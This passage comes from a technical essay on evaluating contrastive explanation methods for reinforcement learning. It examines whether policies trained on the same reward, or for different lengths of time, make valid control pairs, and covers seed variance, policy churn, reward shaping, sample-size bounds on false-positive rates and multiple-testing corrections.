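
Two later papers address related problems. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) also contrasts two policies using the states where they diverge. It groups those states into regions a person can interpret and compares the policies' expected outcomes, but it does not retest the driving method. In the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), participants generally preferred a complete description of a policy to a contrastive one when the complete description was the same length or shorter. When the contrastive explanation was much shorter, there was no significant difference between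 the two. This result does not bear on false positives, but it suggests that even a correct contrast may not be what users find most helpful.

Jasmina Gajcin, the driving study's first author, moved on to a different kind of explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, 2023) outlines a dissertation on counterfactuals, which show a user a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. The finished thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025), lists the driving study among early works that informed it but that it does not directly cover. Gajcin reports that people in one of the thesis's user studies found it difficult to compare agents with different preferences using counterfactual explanations, so the problem the driving method was meant to solve was evidently still open.

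The thesis also makes a narrower claim for the driving method, describing it as assuming that both policies perform the task adequately and have the same abilities. If so, a user has to establish equal ability before applying the method, and the comparisons with undertrained policies test what happens when that assumption fails. The 2021 paper claims more, presenting the method itself as a way to tell differences in ability from differences in preference.

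The closest thing to a criticism comes from *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey that Gajcin wrote with Ivana Dusparic, another of the study's authors. It restates the filter's conditions and repeats the sample sentence, but adds no new controls. In its discussion of methods that summarise an agent's behaviour, the survey objects that many rely on Q-values, which are only the agent's own approximations and are difficult to compare between agents. It doesn't apply this objection to the driving method, but the filter compares two agents' Q-values each time it checks whether a disagreement is a matter of preference.

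## Do two policies trained on the same reward behave the same?

Two policies trained on the same reward often behave differently. Repeated runs of the same training setup can produce policies that score differently, choose different actions in the same states and move in visibly different ways. This matters for the driving study because Gajcin and colleagues inferred from the training setup alone that the two policies in a same-preference pair had the same abilities and preferences.

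### How one recipe leads to different strategies

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of randomness in a training run. Internal randomness comes from the algorithm and includes the network's initial weights. External randomness comes from the environment, which may respond differently to the same action. A random seed fixes only the internal randomness, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge if the environment is unpredictable.

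Initial weights matter because they determine which action looks best before the agent has learned anything. The agent tries that action more often, so it improves its estimate of that action's value first. Exploration, the random actions an agent takes to discover alternatives, can correct this early bias or reinforce it. In the driving study, the share of random actions fell to its final level of 1 per cent, apparently after the first tenth of training. A car that had seldom merged in front by then would have had few chances to learn how much reward doing so would bring.

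Greedy action choice also magnifies small differences. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound for softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value. The bound uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with zero meaning identical. In any one state,

KL(π₁, π₂) ≤ 2 max |Q₁ − Q₂| / temperature

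where the maximum runs over the actions, and a high temperature makes the choice more even. If two runs' Q-values differ by at most 0.02 and the temperature is 1, the divergence can't exceed 0.04. At a temperature of 0.001 the limit is 40, which guarantees almost nothing. A greedy policy is what remains as the temperature falls to zero, so there an error of 0.02 can be enough to change the action.

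*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that, in a typical run of DQN on Atari video games, a single update of the network changed the greedy action in about 10 per cent of all states. The driving study also used DQN. If one update can change that many actions, it is not surprising that separately trained drivers disagreed thousands of times.

### Two routes to the same goal

Agents may also learn different strategies because a task can have several best policies. On an open 10-by-10 grid, every shortest path between opposite corners has nine moves right and nine up, in any order, so there are 48,620 shortest paths. If the reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the far corner, all of these paths get the same reward.

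A simpler example is a 3-by-3 grid with the centre square blocked. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching the top right. It can go up twice and then right twice, or right twice and then up twice. With a discount of 0.9 per step, either route is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from the start.

Policy A happens to find the upper route first. As A repeats that route, Q-learning passes the value of the goal back along it, and A's estimate for going up approaches 7.29. A has rarely completed the lower route, so its estimate for going right is still 2. Policy B happens to find the lower route first, so its estimates are reversed. Both policies reach the goal as fast as possible, but they choose different actions in the first state.

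These two policies would pass Gajcin and colleagues' filter. Softmax over the two useful actions gives 0.995 to the action each policy prefers. The starting state has a value of 7.29 under both policies. Two steps later the policies are in opposite corners, and each one's position has a value of 9 under that policy. The explanation would be that A prefers smaller x and larger y than B.

Whether this is a false positive depends on what "prefers" means. If it describes where A goes, the sentence is true and could be useful, since someone choosing a delivery robot may care a good deal whether it goes past the nursery or the car park. If it means that A weighs its objectives differently from B, the sentence is false, because both learned from the same reward, which values the two routes equally. A developer who believed this second meaning would wrongly look for the cause in the reward.

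The driving paper defines a preference difference in terms of the policies' "individual inclinations", which could come from the reward or from luck. The controls only make sense if these inclinations come from the reward.

More training runs can show whether the route is due to chance. If ten new seeds split about evenly between the routes, it depends on chance in the individual run. If all ten go up, chance is a poor explanation, since ten fair coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 500 attempts. Something the runs share would then be responsible, but not necessarily a reward that favours going up. It could be a rule that breaks ties in favour of the first action on the list.

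Longer training might remove A's confidence without changing its route. Through occasional random moves, A would eventually learn that going right is also worth 7.29, and tiny errors in its estimates would then decide which way it goes. The filter's importance threshold would reject the disagreement as a near-tie, though it accepted the same disagreement before A had learned the value of going right.

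The same could happen in the merging task, near the progress weight at which the cars switch from merging behind to merging in front. The paper discusses its behavioural measurements for the A policies and the baseline, but not for the B policies, so readers can't tell whether every same-preference pair shared a strategy. If a pair didn't, the filter's zero would correctly indicate that the two policies had the same reward but miss the difference in how they drove.

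### What repeated runs have found

The problem was well known before the driving study. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, then a widely used algorithm, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them across training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

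That p-value needs some caution because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper doesn't explain how this split was chosen. A split picked because it looked dramatic would exaggerate how often the problem occurs. The example still shows that an average over five runs can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that none of the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five. It also plots two supposedly different algorithms whose true performance is the same, which is in effect a negative control for comparing algorithms.

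Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, asked how much of the variation came from the seed. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and recorded the final scores of 100 games for every trained agent. For some combinations of algorithm and game, the ten agents had similar spreads of scores, so looking at only a few games from each could have suggested differences between seeds that weren't there. In Space Invaders, scores formed two clusters only when the agents were pooled, but for one of the algorithms in Q*bert, each agent's scores formed two clusters. Those Q*bert agents averaged about 2,425 points, one of the scores they were least likely to get.

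These early studies measured scores, which only partly reveal strategy. A and B on the small grid use different strategies but score exactly the same, and two drivers with different scores might follow the same plan with different skill.

More recently, Eaton and colleagues compared actions directly. They trained 15 agents per method on Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout and checked how often each pair chose the same action on a fixed set of states from expert play. Rounding the Q-values to a coarse grid made the agents agree more. Eaton and colleagues attribute this partly to small gaps between the values of the best actions, so many disagreements were apparently between actions with nearly equal values. On Breakout, agents with rounded values and no other adjustment agreed more but scored poorly, so higher agreement doesn't show that agents play well.

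*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest evidence of different strategies. It reports results for ten training seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Two standard algorithms achieved high returns, but the divergence between runs was very large. In three runs, a running robot started from the same position but moved in recognisably different ways. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

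The size of the divergence is harder to interpret than the pictures. Each policy in the study chooses from a bell curve of possible movements. For two curves of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the squared width. If the centres are 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 when the width is 0.1 and 50 when the width is 0.01, so policies with narrow curves can have a large divergence while moving almost alike. The study therefore also measured the distance between the chosen actions over 100 steps. Its proposed training method, which keeps the policy more random where value estimates are uncertain, reduced both measures. With well-chosen settings, it cut the divergence about a hundredfold without lowering returns, so much of the variation wasn't necessary for good performance.

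Some training recipes produce much more consistent behaviour than this. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks, differing only in their random seed, to drive a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs before running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to compare behaviour exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. Eighty-two of the policies behaved identically and always finished the jobs, while the other 18 failed at least some of the time.

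These networks, though, learned by copying an expert's actions from a fixed data set rather than by reinforcement, which removes exploration as a source of variation. Agents that learn from reward alone aren't shown which of two equally good actions to choose, but this data set contained one correct action for each state, so all 100 networks were trained to make the expert's choice.

Seeds can also produce large differences in ability. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plotted the final returns of 50 seeds of one Q-learning variant in a simulated gene-therapy task, and found a dense cluster of poor policies and a wide spread of better ones. Sixteen seeds ended up completing the sequence the task depends on at most 15 per cent of the time. If a researcher picked two of the 50 seeds at random, there would be about a 44 per cent chance that exactly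 one of them was among those 16.

Positive comparisons have the same weakness. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that can act or abstain, trained three seeds on each of two rewards and measured what it calls behavioural dependence. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. A study with one run per reward could have found a gap of 0.18, no gap, or a small gap in the opposite direction. Three seeds are too few to estimate either average precisely, but they show that one run per reward can't establish the rewards' effects.

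### Different rewards with the same best policy

A control pair can also come from two rewards that differ on paper but have the same best policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is the simplest case. Potential-based shaping is less obvious. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount. Entering a state with a high potential earns a bonus, and leaving it costs one. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions come to

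γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between cancels. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can change where it started. The true Q-value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

On the small grid, let the top-left corner have a potential of 1 and every other square a potential of 0. An agent taking the upper route now gets 0.9 for entering the corner and loses 1 for leaving it. Discounted to the start, these amounts are +0.81 and −0.81. The table compares this with a bonus of 0.9 for entering the corner and no penalty for leaving.

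| Reward | Upper route | Lower route | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 7.29 | 7.29 | Reference |
| Goal plus shaping | 7.29 | 7.29 | Control pair with the reference |
| Goal plus plain bonus | 8.10 | 7.29 | Positive comparison with the reference |

Of the last two rewards, only the plain bonus changes which route is best, though their code looks almost the same and a reader might conclude that both favour the corner. A method meant to find how policies weigh their objectives should report a difference for the plain bonus and none for the shaped reward.

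The guarantee applies to the best policy, but a finite training run may not find it. Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards of HalfCheetah by various constants, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, and trained with another algorithm, DDPG. In one setting the agent failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01, and the effects were inconsistent between environments. Shaping might also change which of several best policies an agent finds. An exploring agent receives the bonus for reaching the corner before it learns about the penalty for leaving, so more seeds might settle on the upper route even though it is worth no more.

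Applying the change after training would be safer. The tester takes two policies that already disagree, runs the explanation method, and then alters one policy's stored Q-values as scaling or shaping would have. Neither policy's actions change, so the explanation shouldn't change either. This requires no extra training, and the two policies still disagree as often as before, whereas a policy and its copy would not disagree at all.

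Gajcin and colleagues' filter would probably fail such a test. Scaling changes the importance score, as in the earlier example with halved rewards. Shaping doesn't change that score, because adding the same constant to every action's Q-value leaves the softmax unchanged, but it does affect the comparison of state values. If Q-values run from 0 to 10 and the disagreement state has a potential of 2, its normalised value for the altered policy drops by 0.2. This is twice the permitted difference, so the filter would discard a disagreement it had previously accepted. The likely error is a missed preference, which a control that counts only false positives would not detect.

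### Checking that a pair is alike

Training two policies the same way doesn't guarantee that they behave alike, so the tester has to measure how similar their behaviour is. The measurement shouldn't use the same quantities as the explanation method, which rules out Q-values for the driving method. The tester could instead compare the share of episodes in which the car merges in front, the crash rate, the average speed and the gap between the cars at the merge. Gajcin and colleagues recorded two of these for their positive comparisons and could have done the same for A and B.

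The tester should choose the behavioural measures before running the explanation method. Any two policies differ in some way, so a tester who has already seen a false positive can usually find a behavioural difference to excuse it.

The comparison also depends on which states are used. Eaton and colleagues used a fixed set from expert play, which puts every agent in the same situations but may include some that the agents never reach. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* pools the states that all ten of its policies visit, and argues that a difference in gait shows up partly in where the robot goes. For a control pair, it is better to pool the states visited by either policy, because an explanation of behaviour should concern situations that occur.

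The tester also has to decide how large a difference still counts as "no difference". If aggressive and cautious drivers differ by 3 units in average speed, the tester might require a control pair to differ by no more than 0.3. The whole range of uncertainty around the measured difference has to fall within that margin, which an equivalence test checks formally. A non-significant t-test isn't enough, because a handful of noisy episodes can produce one even when the policies differ.

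Some of the noise appears even when the same policy is tested twice. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn from human demonstrations, measured this separately by running the same trained policy twice on the same ten object placements, for twelve pairs of test blocks. For one type of policy, ACT, the four seeds differed no more than chance would allow. SmolVLA's seeds differed by more than chance, and the difference was in whether the arm started moving at all, which an average success rate could easily have hidden.

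Training several seeds per reward would let the tester sort policies by strategy before pairing them. For example, of ten drivers trained with the same reward weight, eight might merge behind and two in front. Two drivers from the group of eight form a strict control, as long as they still choose different actions often enough that the method could misread the differences. A pair with one driver from each group is a control only for claims about objectives, because a report that one of them ends up further ahead would be correct.

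Even policies that match exactly in one test can behave differently under other conditions. Gross and colleagues took five of their taxi-driving policies that had matched exactly and raised the number of jobs. With six jobs, three still always finished, one finished with probability 0.875 and one with probability 0.5. With seven, the probabilities ranged from 0 to 1. The importance ranking of the input features also differed among the five, so a method that explains which inputs a policy relies on might have been right to report a difference between them even before the number of jobs was raised.

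## Does a difference in training time change only ability?

Longer training usually makes an agent more capable, but it can also change the agent's strategy, and it changes many individual decisions that have little to do with ability or strategy. A pair of agents that differ only in training time is therefore a reasonable control for claims about how two agents weigh their objectives, but a weaker one for claims about how they behave.

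### What the pair holds fixed

Both policies in a training-time pair learn from the same reward. The tester varies only the number of training steps, which changes how much each policy has learned, so a method that reports a difference in how they weigh their objectives is wrong.

Other things often change along with the number of training steps. Gajcin and colleagues trained their undertrained driver as a separate model. Its random exploration, like the full driver's, probably fell to the final level after a tenth of the run. If so, it stopped exploring widely after 1,000 steps, and the full driver after 10,000. The undertrained driver would then differ from the full driver at step 10,000, because it had far less time to discover alternatives. A tester can avoid this by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, during a single run, since two checkpoints share their initial weights,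 exploration schedule and early experience.

More training steps do not guarantee more ability. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many implementations return the last policy of a run, even though it may not be the best one the run produced. It adds that performance estimates from training data tend to be higher than those from a separate evaluation. A tester should therefore score both policies on fresh episodes before calling one weaker.

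### A half-trained driver can look cautious

In the driving task, an agent loses 1,000 points for a crash, while even the most aggressive drivers earn at most 4 points per step for progress. An agent might well learn about the crash penalty first. The driving study did not track the order in which its policies learned things, so the following example is hypothetical.

Suppose the correction size α is 0.1 and every estimate starts at 0. Twenty crashes after the same action in the same state bring that action's estimate down to about −880. One successful merge raises the estimate for the final action to only 100, and in the simplest form of Q-learning it leaves the estimates for all the earlier actions unchanged. At this stage the agent has learned to avoid the other car but has learned little about the reward for passing it, so it drops back. Tens of thousands of steps later, it has merged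 often enough to learn that going in front brings more reward.

The early checkpoint drives slowly and merges behind, while the later one drives fast and merges in front. Someone comparing them would probably conclude that the early one prefers safety. The driving method could lead to the same mistake. The table gives invented Q-values, with normalised values in brackets, for a state in which the early policy slows down and the later one speeds up.

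| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Range of Q-values | −900 to 200 | −1,000 to 1,000 |
| Best Q-value in the disagreement state | 110 (0.918) | 850 (0.925) |
| Best Q-value in its own outcome | 150 (0.955) | 940 (0.970) |

Both differences in normalised value are far below the threshold of 0.1. If each policy's chosen action also leads the others by ten points, the importance is close to 1 and the disagreement passes the filter. The explanation would then attribute a preference for lower speed to the early policy. The raw values show the difference in ability, with an expected 110 points for one policy and 850 for the other. Normalisation removes this difference by measuring each policy against its own best.

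The undertrained drivers in the actual study did not produce this error, but according to Gajcin and colleagues, they had learned no meaningful strategy. The early driver in this example has learned half of one. The method is more likely to go wrong with a half-trained driver like this, and the study did not include one.

An agent that has learned almost nothing can also look determined. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, one agent made little progress at a skiing game. Whenever the researchers compared two versions of its policy, the chosen action had changed either in all the sampled states or in none, which suggests that its Q-values hardly depended on the state. A driving agent with this fault might accelerate everywhere, and a summary of its behaviour could easily describe this as a preference for speed.

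Recording behaviour throughout training would help a tester recognise such cases. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the game Frogger. They plotted the share of time the agent spent in particular regions of the screen over 2,000 episodes, averaged over 100 training runs. If a poor player spends most of its time on the road because it rarely survives to reach the river, a curve like this would show the share of time on the road falling as the agent improves.

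Language-model agents show a similar drift. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents that began reinforcement learning from two different supervised starting points. Among the smaller models, one agent's attempts became steadily shorter, while the other's began to lengthen late in training, although the objective stayed the same throughout. A method that compared an early checkpoint with a late one could report a preference for brevity that nobody had put into the reward.

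### When the difference is supposed to show

Amitai and Amir used a pair of agents with different training times for the opposite purpose. They wanted people to notice the difference, and tested whether clips of the agents disagreeing helped more than HIGHLIGHTS, which makes a separate reel of important moments for each agent.

Their first study used three Frogger agents with the same reward. Two were the expert and mid-range agents described earlier, which differ only in that the mid-range agent had half as much training. The third trained as long as the expert but was worse at perceiving oncoming cars. It averaged about 55,000 points, compared with the mid-range agent's 50,000. Each average comes from ten games, so the ranking of the two weaker agents is less certain than the expert's lead.

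Amitai and Amir recruited 74 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two kinds of summary. For each pair of agents, participants watched two videos, chose the better player, explained their choice and rated their confidence. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. In the HIGHLIGHTS group, each video showed one agent. In the other group, both videos showed both agents, with a different agent in the lead each time.

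The group that saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. The disagreement clips raised the success rate by about 49 percentage points on both pairs that included the expert and by 24 points on the third. These figures come from the effect sizes Amitai and Amir report, which are rank-biserial correlations. For right-or-wrong answers, this correlation equals the difference between the groups' success rates.

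However, participants were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of summary, and those who chose correctly were about equally confident in both groups. A developer who asked users only whether they liked the explanations would have missed a very large difference in how well the explanations worked.

The HIGHLIGHTS group's impression that the expert was "indecisive" is more worrying. The expert and the mid-range agent had the same reward and differed in training time, but viewers saw a difference in temperament that favoured the weaker agent. Here people made the mistake that the driving study's controls were designed to catch in a formula.

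The second study examined differences in behaviour with 45 participants. Three highway-driving agents trained for 2,000 episodes each with different rewards. One reward favoured speed and a clear lane ahead, another favoured distance from nearby vehicles, and the third favoured speed and the rightmost lane. Every participant saw both kinds of summary, in random order, and answered two questions per pair about which agent showed a trait more strongly. The reward functions determined the correct answers.

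Participants comparing the distance-keeping driver with the right-lane driver gave significantly more correct answers with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS reels (p = 0.014). Most of that advantage came from one question on which the HIGHLIGHTS reel was misleading. Disagreement clips led to fewer correct answers on one question about the other pair, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). In some of those clips, the clear-lane driver had no vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. Most participants found the two methods equally useful.

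Neither study can show how often a summary makes people see a difference that isn't there, because the agents in every pair really did differ. In the highway study, Amitai and Amir dropped the pair with the most similar rewards, the clear-lane and distance-keeping drivers. That made sense for testing whether people can see differences, but it removed the pair closest to a control.

The researchers could easily have added a control by training two experts with different seeds, checking that their scores matched, and letting participants answer that neither was clearly better. The share who still picked a winner would be the false positive rate for that pair. Without the "neither" option, participants would have to name one expert even if they had no impression of which was better.

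HIGHLIGHTS allows an even simpler control, because it could produce two reels of the same agent from different sets of games. If viewers thought the player in one reel was indecisive and the player in the other had a plan, the difference could only come from the selection of clips.

### How fast decisions change during training

Checkpoints much closer together than the Frogger agents also disagree, and far more often than most specialists would expect. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* measures the change between two policies π and π′ in a state s as

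W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

where the sum runs over the actions. For two greedy policies, W is 1 if the chosen action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average over states is the share of states in which they disagree. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10 per cent of states. The median answer was 1,000. For DQN on Atari games, the measured answer was about one.

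An agent's policy keeps changing after the agent has stopped improving. In Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, a single update still changed the action in about 5 per cent of states. Disagreement between two checkpoints is therefore poor evidence that the later one has learned anything.

Training time is also a poor measure of how much the checkpoints' policies differ. R2D2, a larger agent, changed about 6 per cent of its actions per update. The share of states with a changed action rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20 and 60 per cent, so policies 100 updates apart differed little more than policies 20 updates apart. If every state had an independent 6 per cent chance of switching to a new action at each update, about 71 per cent would have changed after 20 updates and nearly all after 100. The lower plateau fits the researchers' suggestion that the changes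 keep happening in the same subset of states.

It matters for an explanation method in which states the agent's choice of action changes during training. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, late changes were concentrated in states where the choice made no difference, such as when the ball was still high above the paddle. Changes in critical states became rare. Early in training, the agent apparently had not yet learned that staying still beside a wall and moving into it have the same effect. An early checkpoint can therefore clearly favour one of two equivalent actions, as the policies on the small grid did.

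In larger games, a tester can't assume that late disagreements are harmless. In the Atari experiments, most switches were between actions with different effects, even in Pong, where only moving up, moving down and staying still matter.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found the same churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC, three widely used algorithms that train a separate policy network. An update for one batch of states also shifts the network's outputs for other states, and these shifts can build up because they affect later updates. Their remedy uses a second batch of states to penalise changes in outputs that the update is not meant to alter. It reduced churn and improved performance in most tests. In one simulated walking task with a widened network, the average return under PPO rose from about 3,014 to 4,917.

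If agents learn better with less churn, much of the change between ordinary checkpoints is unnecessary. But *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* found that these changes help an agent explore during training, and that performance collapsed in most games when the researchers removed both random actions and most of the churn from the agent's behaviour.

### Checkpoints a few updates apart

If a driver visits 20 states per episode, it visits 20,000 over 1,000 episodes. A single update that changed its action in 10 per cent of them, the Atari rate, would produce about 2,000 disagreements, similar to the totals in the driving study. That rate may be too high for this task, because churn tends to rise with the depth of the network and the driving network was shallow. But even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 200 disagreements between two policies with the same reward and almost the same experience.

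Such pairs take almost no extra work to make. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, to stabilise the values it learns from, and the churn researchers used that copy for their measurements. Anyone who trains a DQN agent could save both networks near the end of the run and use them as a control pair.

Comparing two networks a few updates apart would be a demanding test of the driving filter. The networks will usually value the same state similarly, and their Q-values will have nearly the same range. Quirks of normalisation would be much less likely to help the filter than with separately trained networks, so its success would depend mostly on the importance threshold.

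Recent work on checkpoints is better at measuring changes than explaining them. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a robot-control model, three training iterations apart, weight by weight. In the part of the model that produces actions, 96.02 per cent of the weights were identical, although 112 of its 145 blocks of weights contained at least one change. In a part that was frozen during training, all the weights were identical, as expected.

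The frozen part is a control comparison for the measuring procedure. It would have revealed errors such as matching up the wrong weights. But the count doesn't measure how many decisions changed, so an explanation of behaviour has to start from the decisions themselves. A small change in a few weights can reverse a close choice, while a larger change can leave every action the same.

### Choosing the gap

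A large gap in training suits the driving study's test of whether a method mistakes incompetence for preference. But the weaker policy should have learned something, because a method may otherwise reject it only because it doesn't clearly favour any action. A driver that avoids crashes but has not yet learned to overtake makes a better comparison. The Frogger experiment had a suitable pair, since its mid-range agent played decently after half the expert's training.

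Comparing two competent checkpoints separated by little training time is the harder test. Their abilities are almost equal, so a method cannot pass by detecting that one policy is worse.

The tester still has to confirm that the two checkpoints behave alike, because a few updates can switch a greedy driver from merging behind to merging in front. Equal scores are not enough to show this. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, the larger agents reached similar training rewards, but one spread its probability more evenly over possible outputs. Checkpoints from one run also share the route that run happened to find, so they cannot replace pairs trained with different seeds.

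One training run could supply both tests. If the tester saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps and compared each with the final policy, the early comparisons would show whether the method reports poor driving as a preference, and the late ones would show whether it reports churn as a preference. If false positives were most common in the middle of the run, the half-trained policies would be the likely cause, and a study with only a 10,000-step and a 100,000-step driver would miss them.

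## How many control comparisons are enough?

A tester needs 59 independently trained control pairs with no false positives to be 95 per cent confident that a method reports false preferences on fewer than 5 per cent of such pairs. The driving study had eight pairs, some of which shared a policy. Eight pairs with no false positives are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 31 per cent.

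### Why 18,000 disagreements are not 18,000 tests

Users of the driving method want to know whether to believe what it reports about two policies, usually new ones. The relevant error rate is therefore the share of newly trained control pairs on which the method would report a preference. Each control pair counts as one yes-or-no result, no matter how often its two policies disagree.

All the disagreements in a comparison come from the same two networks, so they are not independent samples. For example, one extreme Q-value can distort all of a network's normalised values, which may cause the filter to reject thousands of disagreements. Running more episodes would describe these two policies more precisely, but it would not show whether the result holds for other policies.

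*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on language models that shows why the number of training runs matters. Sixteen runs started at an accuracy of 13.5 per cent and gained 4.5 points on average. The best run finished at 80 per cent, so it alone accounts for about nine-tenths of the total gain. Estimating how often such a run occurs would require more runs, because asking more questions would only measure that run's accuracy more precisely.

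Pairs that share a policy are not independent, so ten policies give only five independent pairs. In the driving study, both control pairs at each reward weight share policy A, so treating the eight pairs as independent overstates the number of independent comparisons.

### What zero false positives can rule out

Let f be the chance that the method reports a false preference on a newly trained control pair. With n independent pairs, the chance of no false positives at all is (1 − f)ⁿ. A method with f = 0.2, for example, would pass eight pairs about 17 per cent of the time. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set the chance of that result to 5 per cent and solve for f:

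(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. If the rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Independent pairs, none with a false positive | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For the driving study's four same-preference pairs alone, the bound on the method's error rate is 53 per cent. Pooling them with the training-time pairs lowers it to 31 per cent, but the method might have different error rates on the two kinds of control. Counting all 18,451 disagreements as independent tests would give a bound of 0.016 per cent, nearly 2,000 times lower than the pooled one. The true error rate may well be small, but eight pairs are too few to establish that.

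*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how easily a small sample can miss a rare failure. About 5 per cent of DQN runs performed very badly in PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. A sample of ten runs had roughly a 60 per cent chance of including none of these failures, which would make the algorithm look reliable. By the same arithmetic, an explanation method that fails on 5 per cent of control pairs would have about a two in three chance of passing all the pairs in a test of eight.

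Researchers already report similar bounds for training outcomes. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives an interval of 0 to 7.1 per cent for an event that occurred in none of 50 seeds. The formula above gives an upper bound of 5.8 per cent for the same result because it is one-sided, while the paper's interval is two-sided.

Counting yes-or-no results requires no assumption about the shape of the data. This is an advantage in reinforcement learning, where results often don't follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. Only about 32 per cent of the resulting score distributions showed no significant departure from a bell curve. On one task, the PPO algorithm failed in 30 per cent of its runs, and the usual range of the mean plus or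 minus a standard deviation did not include those failures.

A test that allows no false positives will also reject many good methods. A method with a true false-positive rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of passing a test of 59 pairs. The tester can raise that chance by training more pairs and allowing a few false positives, while keeping the upper bound on the rate below 5 per cent.

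| Independent pairs | False positives allowed | Chance that a method with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The tester has to choose a row before seeing any results. Someone who starts with 59 pairs, finds one false positive and then trains 34 more gives the method a second chance to pass, which the calculation doesn't allow for. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for a related problem, comparing the scores of different algorithms. The test adds a few runs at a time and corrects for the repeated looks at the data.

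These numbers are large by the standards of the field. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at a leading 2022 conference and found 18 that used a popular set of simulated robots. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

### Ten features, ten chances of a false positive

The last stage of the driving method also tests ten state features, each at the 0.05 level, and Gajcin and colleagues mention no correction for the number of tests. If no feature differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. About four in ten control pairs that reached this stage would then produce a sentence about a preference, even if each test had a false-positive rate of exactly 5 per cent. If only the five features of the agent's own car can differ, the figure is 23 per cent.

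*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) describes the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten features, each p-value would have to be below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

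The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, define as the expected value of the number of false findings divided by the number of all findings. If there are no findings, the ratio counts as zero. For m tests and a target rate of 5 per cent, the procedure is:

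1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a limit of 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and report that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value.

The following p-values are invented.

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Position along the road | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Position across the road | 0.016 | 0.015 |
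| 4 | Steering angle | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Heading | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | Features of the second car | 0.20 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 |

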